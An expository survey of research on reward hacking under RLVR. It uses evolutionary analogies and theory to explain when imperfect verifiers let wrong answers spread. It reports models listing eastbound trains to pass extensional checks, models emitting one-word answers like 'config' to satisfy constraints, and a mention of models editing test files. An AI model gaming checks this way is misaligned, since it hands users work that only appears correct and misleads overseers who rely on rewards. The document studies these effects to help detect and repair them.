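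Peter Lipton objected that selection explains less than this suggests. If a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why all its members have red hair, but not why Arthur, a member, has red hair. Similarly, the verifier explains why all the accepted median functions pass the tests, but not why any particular function passes. That explanation is different for a correct function and for the faulty one.

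### When it pays to ignore the evidence

Selection can fail to produce truth-tracking even if it rewards only correct responses, as a model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on evolutionary epistemology shows. An organism faces one of two states, S₁ or S₂, and has two responses, R₁, which is best in S₁, and R₂, which is best in S₂. The article mentions a sea moss that can grow spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs, though growing them takes resources. If S₁ is the absence of slugs and S₂ is their presence, then R₁ is growing no spines and R₂ is growing them.

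Suppose slugs are absent 90% of the time, the detector is right 80% of the time whether or not slugs are present, and the right response scores 1 and the wrong one 0.

| Strategy | Payoff without slugs (90%) | Payoff with slugs (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grow spines | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Follow the detector | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Selection favours the moss that ignores its detector. Following the detector gains 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 by catching slugs but loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 through false alarms. In general, with Wᵢⱼ as the fitness from response i in state j, following the detector beats always choosing R₁ if

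Pr(R₂|S₂) / (1 − Pr(R₁|S₁)) > Pr(S₁)(W₁₁ − W₂₁) / [(1 − Pr(S₁))(W₂₂ − W₁₂)].

Here the left side is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the right side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the condition fails. It would hold if the detector were right more than 90% of the time, or if growing spines when slugs are present were worth 3 instead of 1, which would lower the right side to 3.

The detector does carry information, since the chance that slugs are present is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, when it signals them and about 3% when it does not. But both figures are below 50%, so the best response is the same either way, and selection does nothing to preserve the difference.

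The same can happen in training. Suppose a model must say whether programs contain a bug, and 90% of them do not. If it reads the code and judges correctly 80% of the time, it earns less than it would by always answering "no bug". The verifier makes no mistakes, yet the reward favours a policy that does not read the code. If half the programs had bugs, reading the code would earn 0.8 on average and always answering "no bug" would earn only 0.5.

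### Perception tuned to payoffs

Hoffman and colleagues argue that selection generally drives accurate perception to extinction. In their main example, animals compete for territories that contain between 0 and 100 units of a resource such as water. The payoff is highest near 50 units and falls on both sides, since too much water can be as deadly as too little. Each animal sees a territory as one of four colours.

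Repeated simulations pitted two kinds of animal against each other, both of which see a quantity as colours. The first kind sees the quantity in order, with red for 0 to 25, then yellow, green and blue. When it sees green, it knows that the quantity is between 50 and 75, but the payoff could be almost anything from very good to poor. Yellow is no more informative about the payoff. The second kind sees blue where the payoff is highest and red where it is lowest, so very small and very large quantities look the same to it. The second kind routinely drove the first to extinction. The first had a chance only when the payoff steadily rose or fell with the quantity. A later paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, proves a similar theorem, that a strategy that maximises expected payoff without estimating the state of the world does consistently better than one that estimates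 that state first.

The result is narrower than it sounds, because "accurate" here means that the colours preserve the order of the quantities. The payoff-tuned animal gets that order wrong, but its perception still depends on the world, since blue would change to red if the quantity rose from 50 to 100. By Nozick's standard, the animal may well track whether a territory is worth having, though not how much the territory contains.

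Such perception can fail when conditions change. Dragonflies find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light, which shiny tombstones also reflect. Some lay their eggs on the tombstones, where the eggs cannot survive.

#### More than one task

Most animals use the same eyes for many purposes. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog sees only whether a pool is good for eggs, fresh and very salty pools look alike, and it cannot tell where to eat.

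They tested the idea with simulated animals that saw 11 quantities of a resource in just two colours. An animal always knew which task it was doing and could choose accordingly, but it saw each quantity in the same colour for every task. Animals with higher total payoffs left more offspring, with occasional mutations. With one task, the most common way of seeing preserved the order of the quantities in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman and colleagues had found. That share rose to 12% with five tasks and 97% with 2,000.

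The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. With just two tasks, accurate perception won in every simulation when the tasks rewarded very different quantities, in 91% when their payoff curves overlapped by about half, and in about 10% when the curves were nearly identical.

Berke and colleagues also explain when the result should fail. If animals can perceive along more dimensions than they have tasks, each dimension can serve a single task, and perception can stay tuned to payoffs. The result also requires similar quantities to have similar payoffs, because otherwise animals would gain nothing from seeing the order of those quantities.

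### What carries over to trained models

When a verifier accepts all correct answers and no others, reward matches truth, and Hoffman and colleagues expect accurate perception to survive. Their pessimism applies to verifiers that accept some wrong answers or reject some correct ones. But even a perfect verifier can reward a policy for ignoring evidence, as in the bug example, or for memorising the answer key.

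The simulations by Berke and colleagues suggest that training on many different tasks could help, because a shortcut that works on one task fails on others. But a large network may have room for a separate shortcut for each kind of task, and the prompt usually reveals which kind it is. Variety also does not prevent the model from learning a shortcut that works on every task. If every coding task shows the model its tests, the model can pass them all by writing programs that return the expected outputs. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) examines the related question of which distinctions a language model must preserve to predict text well.

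Developers can measure the available variants that Fitelson and Sober discuss. Before training, they can sample a base model thousands of times and count how often it solves a problem properly and how often it passes by a trick. Nobody can make a similar count of the false beliefs that early humans might have had about tigers.

Developers can check a model by changing a problem, working out the new answer independently, and seeing whether the model's answer changes with it. Plantinga's broader scepticism therefore does not carry over to models, because it concerns people who doubt their own minds and, he argued, have nothing else to check them with.

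## Selection keeps only the distinctions the check tests

Berke and colleagues found in simulations that animals with many tasks evolve more accurate perception than animals with one. Dalla Riva proved a general version of this result in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026). An agent that perceives the world in one fixed way for all its tasks does best when it keeps every distinction that matters to at least one of them, and it loses nothing by dropping the rest. A checking program's verdict likewise depends on only some of the differences between responses, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show what can happen to the others.

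### Which distinctions a predictor needs

The theory starts from a finite set of possible states of the world, each with a probability. An encoding sorts these states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same group. The agent also faces a set of tasks, some more common than others. A task separates two states if the right response differs between them, and two states are equivalent if no task separates them.

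For language models, Dalla Riva treats each stretch of text as a task in which the right response is a prediction of the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the predictions gave to the tokens that actually came next. For an encoding p, the lowest loss that any predictor can reach is

L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, p(W)),

where W is the world state, C is the text so far and Y is the next token. The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even if the predictor knows the state. The second is the cost of grouping, meaning whatever the exact state would reveal about the next token beyond what its group reveals. This cost is zero if and only if every group contains only equivalent states.

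Many encodings can meet that condition, including one that keeps every state separate. Dalla Riva therefore also measures an encoding's complexity by its entropy (roughly, the number of bits needed to record which group the world is in). The main theorem is that the simplest encoding with no extra loss has exactly one group for each set of equivalent states, so it keeps exactly the distinctions that the tasks support.

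Suppose a ball is red or blue and hollow or solid, with all four combinations equally likely. A model reads a full description of the ball and then completes sentences about it. In one version of the training text, every sentence is about the ball's colour. In the other, one in ten is about whether the ball floats, which only hollow balls do.

| What the encoding keeps | Complexity (bits) | Extra loss, colour only | Extra loss, 10% about floating |
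|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and filling | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Filling | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When every sentence is about colour, the first two encodings predict equally well and the second is simpler. When some sentences are about floating, a model that keeps only the colour has to guess on those sentences. Each guess adds one bit of loss, or 0.1 bits averaged over all sentences. If the model has room for only two groups, it should still keep the colour, because more of the text depends on it.

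A distinction can also be useful but not worth the complexity it adds. Dalla Riva adds a penalty β for each bit of complexity and works out when a model should merge two groups. Here, keeping the filling takes one more bit and reduces the loss by 0.1 bits, so the best encoding drops it when β is above 0.1.

The loss alone does not penalise a model for keeping a distinction that no task uses. The model will drop it only if something else favours simplicity, and Dalla Riva leaves open whether ordinary training does so strongly enough. The loss also does not determine how a model will behave when a new task requires it to distinguish states it has merged, so two models that made the same predictions throughout training can disagree on the new task.

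### Tests on small transformers

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish text less well, and did worst on the Voynich manuscript, a book in an undeciphered script. Separately trained models also disagreed with each other more on the unfamiliar languages, and most of all on the manuscript. The disagreement is more telling, because almost any theory would predict the drop in performance.

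Another experiment used code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Dalla Riva varied how much of the training code kept its brackets, then measured how much more probability each model assigned to valid code than to the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did and 0.78 when all of it did. The models learned the distinction by predicting text in which it mattered, without any code being labelled valid or invalid.

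Dalla Riva also ran selection on the training recipes. Recipes whose models did better on the bracket test left more copies, with some variation. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47% to 89%. Here the test measured the ability Dalla Riva wanted, but Dalla Riva notes that selection might not improve training this way if models can score well by reward hacking.

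### Why the theorem is only an analogy for RLVR

The theorem describes the best possible solution to next-token prediction, which training may not find. It does not address honesty, since a model can preserve a distinction and still give misleading answers. RLVR also differs from this setting because it rewards whole responses and starts from a base model that has already learned many distinctions from text.

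One part of the reasoning carries over. Two ways of answering that get the same verdict on every training prompt earn the same reward, however different they are. For example, the four tests on odd-length lists do not distinguish the faulty median function from a correct one, but a test on an even-length list does. Similarly, in Dalla Riva's theory, new tasks can separate equivalent states but can never make separated states equivalent.

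Neither the analogy nor the simplest model of selection predicts which of two equally rewarded ways of answering will spread. If the base model strongly favours the intended way, a weak check may do little harm.

### Rules that only list the trains

An extensional check, such as a unit test, tests whether the given cases come out right, whatever rule or reasoning produced them. Helff and colleagues used an extensional check in their train problems, where several models listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." Because the same rule can be written in many ways, a program cannot just compare the model's rule with an answer key, so it usually applies the rule to the trains and checks the resulting labels.

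On one problem, GPT-5 mini wrote that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked more like a rule: a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. This is still a list, and it would be useless for a train the model had not seen.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars, for example from "train0" to "t1", while leaving properties such as "red" unchanged. They then apply the model's original answer to the renamed problem. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names does not. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails after the renaming. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works for models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

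The renaming detects only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list the eastbound trains by their properties, with a rule such as "it has a short red car, or a long blue car with three wheels", extended until it covers every eastbound train. Such a rule would still pass after the renaming, so the shortcut counts are a lower bound on how often models failed to find a general pattern.

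#### What the models did

The benchmark has 1,000 problems at 20 levels of difficulty. The eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest.

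The results for the 250 hardest problems show how misleading the extensional check can be. The last column is the total number of shortcuts and rules that survived renaming.

| Model | Rules that survive renaming | Shortcuts | Score on the extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
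| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| GPT-5 chat (classed as without RLVR) | 14% | 0 | 14% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, would rank first by the extensional check, although it found a rule that survived renaming for only 3% of the problems.

In the table, GPT-5 mini found many more real rules with more reasoning effort, but its hacked share also rose, from zero at low effort to about 24% at medium and 35% at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra reasoning to find and exploit shortcuts, but the gain in real rules makes the evidence more mixed. Perhaps the model looks for a rule, fails, and then submits the one answer it knows will fit the labels. As Helff and colleagues acknowledge, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether it does so deliberately.

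Difficulty alone does not explain the lists. GPT-4o never listed the trains, even though it solved only 1% of the hardest problems. But the comparison between models is weak evidence that RLVR is the cause. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which ones had RLVR. GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. Two open models that certainly had RLVR, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, produced none, though Olmo 3.1, which had longer RLVR training, produced 13.

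#### Two training runs that differ only in the verifier

Helff and colleagues therefore tested the cause directly. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the extensional check and the other from the check on renamed problems, with everything else the same. During both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each check would have given, out of 10.

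In the run with the extensional check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the score on renamed problems levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, where the check renamed the trains, the scores stayed together. Renaming removed the reward for listing the trains, and the model did not learn to list them.

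This is good evidence that an extensional check can teach a model to use shortcuts. It is reward hacking only in the loose sense, since the model did not get worse at finding real rules. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for larger models or other kinds of reasoning. They also designed the second check knowing which shortcut to rule out, which someone training a model on a new task might not know.

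### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

The extensional check on trains at least covers every label the model has to explain, but some verifiers check only a small part of what the user asked for. For example, a user might ask for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A short program can check for repeated words but cannot easily judge the recipe, so the reward depends only on whether any word repeats.

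*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained with RLVR on constraints tend to prioritize the constraint. The paper introduces IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraints that did not appear in training. RLVR raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so the model had learned something general about following constraints. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the overall quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

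The model's score on grade-school mathematics fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2, even though the reward did not depend on mathematics either. This fits the point that a model can keep a distinction that nothing tests. Answer quality was more vulnerable, perhaps because a full and helpful answer gives the model more chances to break a constraint.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured constraint satisfaction and answer quality separately. A program checked the constraints, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated quality from 1 to 10. They trained five model set-ups on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written-out reasoning, and Tülu. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while quality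 fell from 4.51 to 2.96. If the designers' goal is quality, this is reward hacking in the strict sense.

Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training. The difficulty of obeying constraints therefore doesn't explain all of the loss, although it may explain some of it, since a tiramisu recipe with no repeated words is bound to be odd. In one such case, the user asked what a piece of code did, with no word used more than five times in the answer. The original model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, its whole answer was the word "config", which also met the constraint and scored 1.

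Both answers pass, so they receive the same reward. Training probably moved the policy from explanations to one-word answers because its explanations vary, and some of the longer ones repeat a word too often, which a one-word answer cannot do. The smallest Qwen3 model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152. Across the five set-ups, quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models.

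Released models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after RLVR, and each satisfied more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers. The training also included other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33. When the same request also asked for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2. Three language models gave those scores. No people rated the answers in these experiments, so the quality scores depend on the judges' standards.

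#### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues also tried to repair the reward without adding a judge. Their method, CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the original model to measure how probable an answer is given the request alone, without the constraint. For example, "Config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation. Before training, the original model answers each prompt with and without the constraint, and the probabilities of these two answers normally set a lower and an upper limit. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its probability lies between the limits. An answer below the lower limit gets only the usual reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

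With this method, the five set-ups satisfied the constraints on 35% of prompts and had an average quality of 4.59, slightly above where they started. So obeying more constraints does not by itself explain the loss of quality under the original reward, although CALIF gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. On three other benchmarks that score answers against detailed written criteria, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone beat them in 14.

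The upper limit was necessary. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded the smallest model simply for more probable answers, it learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than when the reward ignored the request.

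## How wrongly accepted answers spread or die out in training

Training may make a one-word answer far more common than a clear explanation, or the reverse, even when both earn the same reward. This cannot happen in the simplest model of selection, but actual training differs from that model, and the difference can either eliminate wrongly accepted answers or make them dominant.

### Selection as a filter

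The model that multiplies each type's share by its relative fitness has a continuous version, the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker named it in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to R. A. Fisher's work in the 1920s and 1930s. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, apply it to learning algorithms. For an answer i with probability πᵢ and reward rᵢ, the equation is

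dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − p),

where p is the average reward, which is the same as the pass rate when rewards are 0 or 1. Two accepted answers both have a reward of 1, so they grow in proportion and the ratio between them never changes.

Training with a penalty for leaving the base model has the same property at its optimum. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty is

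π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), leaves those of rejected answers unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat it as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

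Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.20, gives an accepted error with probability 0.05 and gives a rejected answer with probability 0.75. If β is 0.46, training raises the odds of an accepted answer about ninefold, and the probabilities become 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. As β approaches zero, they approach 0.80, 0.20 and 0. Accuracy and the rate of accepted errors both quadruple in that limit, while errors remain 20% of accepted answers throughout.

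*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as a filter that removes rejected answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the verifier is imperfect, the remaining answers can include wrong ones.

The result holds for each prompt separately, and pooling prompts can hide it. Suppose the base model passes 80% of the time on an easy prompt with a hacked share of 10%, and 10% of the time on a hard prompt with a hacked share of 50%. The hacked share over both prompts is then 14%. After complete filtering, both prompts pass every time and count equally, so the pooled share roughly doubles to 30%, although it has not changed on either prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out this effect and averages the hacked share over prompts instead.

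### The likelier answer gains

A language model computes a score for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. In the simplest case, with one prompt and a separate score for each answer, an ordinary gradient step changes an answer's score in proportion to πᵢ(rᵢ − p), where πᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ is its reward and p is the average reward. Hennes and colleagues explain that the replicator equation would need a change proportional to rᵢ − p alone. Because of the extra πᵢ, when two answers have the same reward, the more common one gets the larger update.

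For two accepted answers, the result is

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p).

The likelier answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the other until every response passes. In the example, the correct answer's probability starts 0.15 higher than the wrongly accepted answer's, and the pass rate is 0.25, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities initially grows at a rate of 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. The table shows the results of the equations until about 90% of responses pass, first with these starting probabilities and then with them swapped.

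| | Correct | Accepted errors | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Filter | 72% | 18% | 20% |
| Gradient steps | 85% | 5% | 6% |
| Start, swapped | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Filter | 18% | 72% | 80% |
| Gradient steps | 5% | 85% | 94% |

So plain gradient steps do much better than the filter when correct answers start out more likely than accepted errors, and worse when they start out less likely. But this comparison applies to each answer separately. If the 20% of correct responses were ten different solutions with a probability of 2% each, a single accepted error with a probability of 5% would become more likely relative to each of them.

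Some training methods do follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient steps, which measure distance by the change in probabilities instead of the change in scores, follow it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, get the same result by penalising each step for moving away from the current policy. They find that without such a penalty, GRPO ends up with whichever accepted kind of answer was most likely at the start.

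Which answers survive training depends partly on which ones happen to be sampled. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that an answer whose probability is far below one over the group size can hardly recover, because it is almost never sampled and rewarded, while other answers gain probability at its expense. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. Even when the correct answers started out equally likely in a small test policy, GRPO settled on one of them arbitrarily. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random changes in gene frequencies that are largest in small populations. Lochab and colleagues studied the loss of variety among correct solutions, but their argument depends only on the rewards, so it also applies when a correct answer competes with a wrongly accepted one.

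### When the hacked share grows in a network

In a real network the answers share weights instead of having separate scores, and Moya and colleagues work out what this does to the hacked share. They write p_G, p_H and p_N for the probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The pass rate is p = p_G + p_H and the hacked share is q = p_H/p. For each class, the vector s is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, meaning the direction in which a change of weights raises that logarithm fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then

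d/dt log(p_H/p_G) = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term q‖s_H − s_G‖² hack bias. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. The term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with that share, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

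The other term, (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. In the median example, learning to sort lists might make a policy better at writing correct functions, and even better at writing ones that return a middle entry. Leakage would then be positive, and the hacked share would grow even if it were very small. If the policy were learning to handle special cases instead, leakage would probably be negative and could outweigh the hack bias.

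With one prompt, one response in each class and separate scores, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, where q is the hacked share. The hacked share therefore grows only if it is above one half. At a hacked share of 20% and a pass rate of 25%, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.75 × (−1 + 0.4) = −0.1125, which matches the rate found above. In a network, the threshold depends on the weights and can move during training.

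#### When correctness falls

A growing hacked share need not reduce correctness, because the pass rate grows too. Since p_G = p(1 − q), correctness falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. If the pass rate is 50% and rising by 10 points per unit of time, and the hacked share is 20%, the gain is 8 points. The hacked share would have to rise by more than 16 points in the same time to outweigh it. Moya and colleagues prove that reward hacking in the strict sense occurs during exact gradient training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

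Correctness can fall late in a run even if it rose at first. In the swapped example, it rises from 5% to about 7%, returns to 5% by the time 90% of responses pass, and then keeps falling. Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulation with eight prompts and four shared weights. Correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

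They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted, and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, its answers to test prompts passed 99.4% of the time but were correct only 2.2% of the time. The hint made cheating unusually easy, but the result shows that ordinary GRPO, with sampling and a finite number of steps, can nearly eliminate correct answers that were as common as accepted errors in the examples.

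The growth condition is hard to use as a warning because computing s_H and s_G requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to determine this, and they propose using audits.

### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

The formula by Moya and colleagues combines the effects of all prompts. Li and colleagues separate them, using a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9 (64 prompts in total) and answers with a two-digit string from 00 to 99. The verifier accepts the correct answer and, in the main experiment, one wrong answer per prompt.

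The versions of the experiment differ in how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. They range from one where each prompt accepts a different wrong answer to one where a single wrong answer, such as 97, passes on all 64 prompts. In every version, the verifier accepts exactly one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt, so its false-positive rate is always about 1%. An audit that counted the verifier's mistakes would rate all the versions the same.

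The base model had seen a few demonstrations of the accepted wrong answers. It was correct 44% of the time, and its average hacked share was 0.128. After 400 training steps, the average hacked share over ten runs had fallen to 0.025 when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer and risen to 0.160 when all prompts had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one.

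The results firmly establish the fall but not the rise. With the same wrong answer for all prompts, the ten runs ended with hacked shares from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median of 0.11 was below the base model's share.

#### How prompts push against each other

Training on a prompt whose grader accepts the answer 97 makes the model more likely to give that answer. If the grader rejects 97, the answer earns less than the average reward, and training makes it less likely. Both effects spread to other prompts because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

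A wrong answer can spread early in training and die out later. Suppose the pass rate is 40%, the grader wrongly accepts the answer 97 on half the prompts, and the model gives that answer equally often on all of them. Training pushes 97 up with a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the prompts where it is accepted and down with a strength of 0.4 on the rest, so 97 becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, the strengths are 0.2 and 0.8, and 97 becomes less common.

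In general the prompts do not count equally. A prompt has more influence if the model gives the wrong answer there often, and if changing that answer's probability there also changes it elsewhere. Li and colleagues measure the second factor by the inner product K of the gradients of the answer's log-probability on two prompts. For the effect on prompt x of training on prompt x′, the weight is

w(x′) = K(x, x′) · π(97 | x′),

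and the effective share of accepting prompts is their total weight divided by the total weight of all prompts. If all prompts have the same pass rate, this part of the update pushes the wrong answer up when the effective share is above the pass rate and down when it is below. The verifier's false-positive rate does not appear in the condition.

One experiment varied the false-positive rate and the number of prompts sharing an error over the same eightfold range. The number of prompts sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in how the odds of a wrong answer changed, while the false-positive rate explained 12%.

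#### Separate copies for each prompt

If shared weights cause the difference, giving each prompt its own weights should remove it. Li and colleagues made 64 copies of the base model and trained each copy on one prompt. With shared weights, the final hacked share rose by about 0.021 each time the number of prompts accepting the same error doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Even when all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the copies reduced the hacked share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

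Another control kept one base model fixed and changed only the prompts on which the verifier accepted a wrong answer, which the model gave about equally often on all prompts. Training with shared weights suppressed that answer whenever the verifier rejected it on any group of prompts tested, even when the verifier accepted it on half the prompts. In the main experiment, the model had seen each wrong answer demonstrated only on prompts where it was accepted, so it gave that answer less often on the other prompts, and those prompts had less influence. Whether a wrong answer spreads therefore depends on how closely the prompts where the model tends to give it match the prompts where the verifier accepts it.

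#### The learning rate

Whether the hacked share rises or falls also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The table gives the average change in this share with Adam, a standard optimiser.

| Learning rate | Each prompt accepts its own error | All prompts accept the same error | Final reward, same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
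| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

The shared error did better than the separate ones at each of these learning rates, but the amount of hacking varied widely with the learning rate, even with the same verifier and base model. Reward was almost perfect in all four runs with a shared error, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues report results for the smallest learning rate that reached nearly the best reward, which here was 0.001. The main result therefore comes from a cautious choice of learning rate, and tripling that rate turns a doubtful rise in hacking into a very large one.

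Amplification was clearer with other training methods. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the hacked share rose by 0.66 with a shared error but fell by 0.10 with separate errors. With plain gradient steps and a shared error, almost every accepted answer ended up wrong.

A penalty for moving away from the base model moved the results back towards the filter's, as the theory predicts. With separate errors, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the hacked share at its starting level, but accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%, because the penalty also prevented training from removing errors. Such a penalty is useful only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

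#### Two repairs of equal size

Li and colleagues then trained a base model with a verifier that made both kinds of error. For each of the 64 prompts, the verifier accepted one wrong answer shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. They compared two repairs to the verifier, each of which eliminated 64 mistaken acceptances. One removed the shared wrong answer from every prompt, and the other removed the prompt-specific answers.

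At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy after training was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the separate errors removed, a gap of 8 points. At 0.003 the gap was 38 points, with a wide 95% interval of 22 to 55.

Shared weights do not account for all of this gap. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt also showed a gap of 6 points, because the base model gave one kind of wrong answer more often than the other. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 32 at the higher learning rate and 2 at the lower one, which is too few to distinguish from zero. The advice to fix widespread errors first is sensible, but how much it helps depends on the learning rate.

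#### From multiplication to language models

A language model can make the same mistake in different words. In the multiplication task, a shared error is a single string, but a list of eastbound trains has different names in every problem. These lists would behave like a shared error only if the network produces them in much the same way, so that reinforcing one makes the others more likely. Li and colleagues make the same point in their theory but could not test it with two-digit answers.

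They also planted the wrong answers in the base model, whereas a policy in real training may have to discover a trick first. Their condition for the direction of the push describes only part of what happens between prompts, and the part it leaves out is about as large. It had the same sign as the exact effect in 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual cases. It is more useful for deciding what to measure in a larger model than for predicting whether a given error will spread.

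### Inherited or amplified errors

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only inherits accepted errors from the base model or also amplifies them. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang's comparison of leaky and repaired test suites supports inheritance, while experiments by Khalifa and colleagues support amplification, because a trace of hacking in earlier training grew under RLVR.

Part of the disagreement may be about words, because the same result can be called inheritance or amplification depending on the measure. In the filter example, the hacked share stays at 20%, which would be reported as inheritance, while accepted errors rise from 5% to 20% of all responses, which would be reported as amplification. A share pooled across prompts can also rise when nothing changes within any prompt. Studies can be compared only if they report the same quantity.

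Li and colleagues suggest that the studies also differ in how many tasks each error works on. The mistakes in Zhang's test suites are specific to each task, so a wrong program that passes one suite is of little use on other tasks. Khalifa's models could edit the test file, which works on every task. This would explain why hacking grew in Khalifa's study but not in Zhang's.

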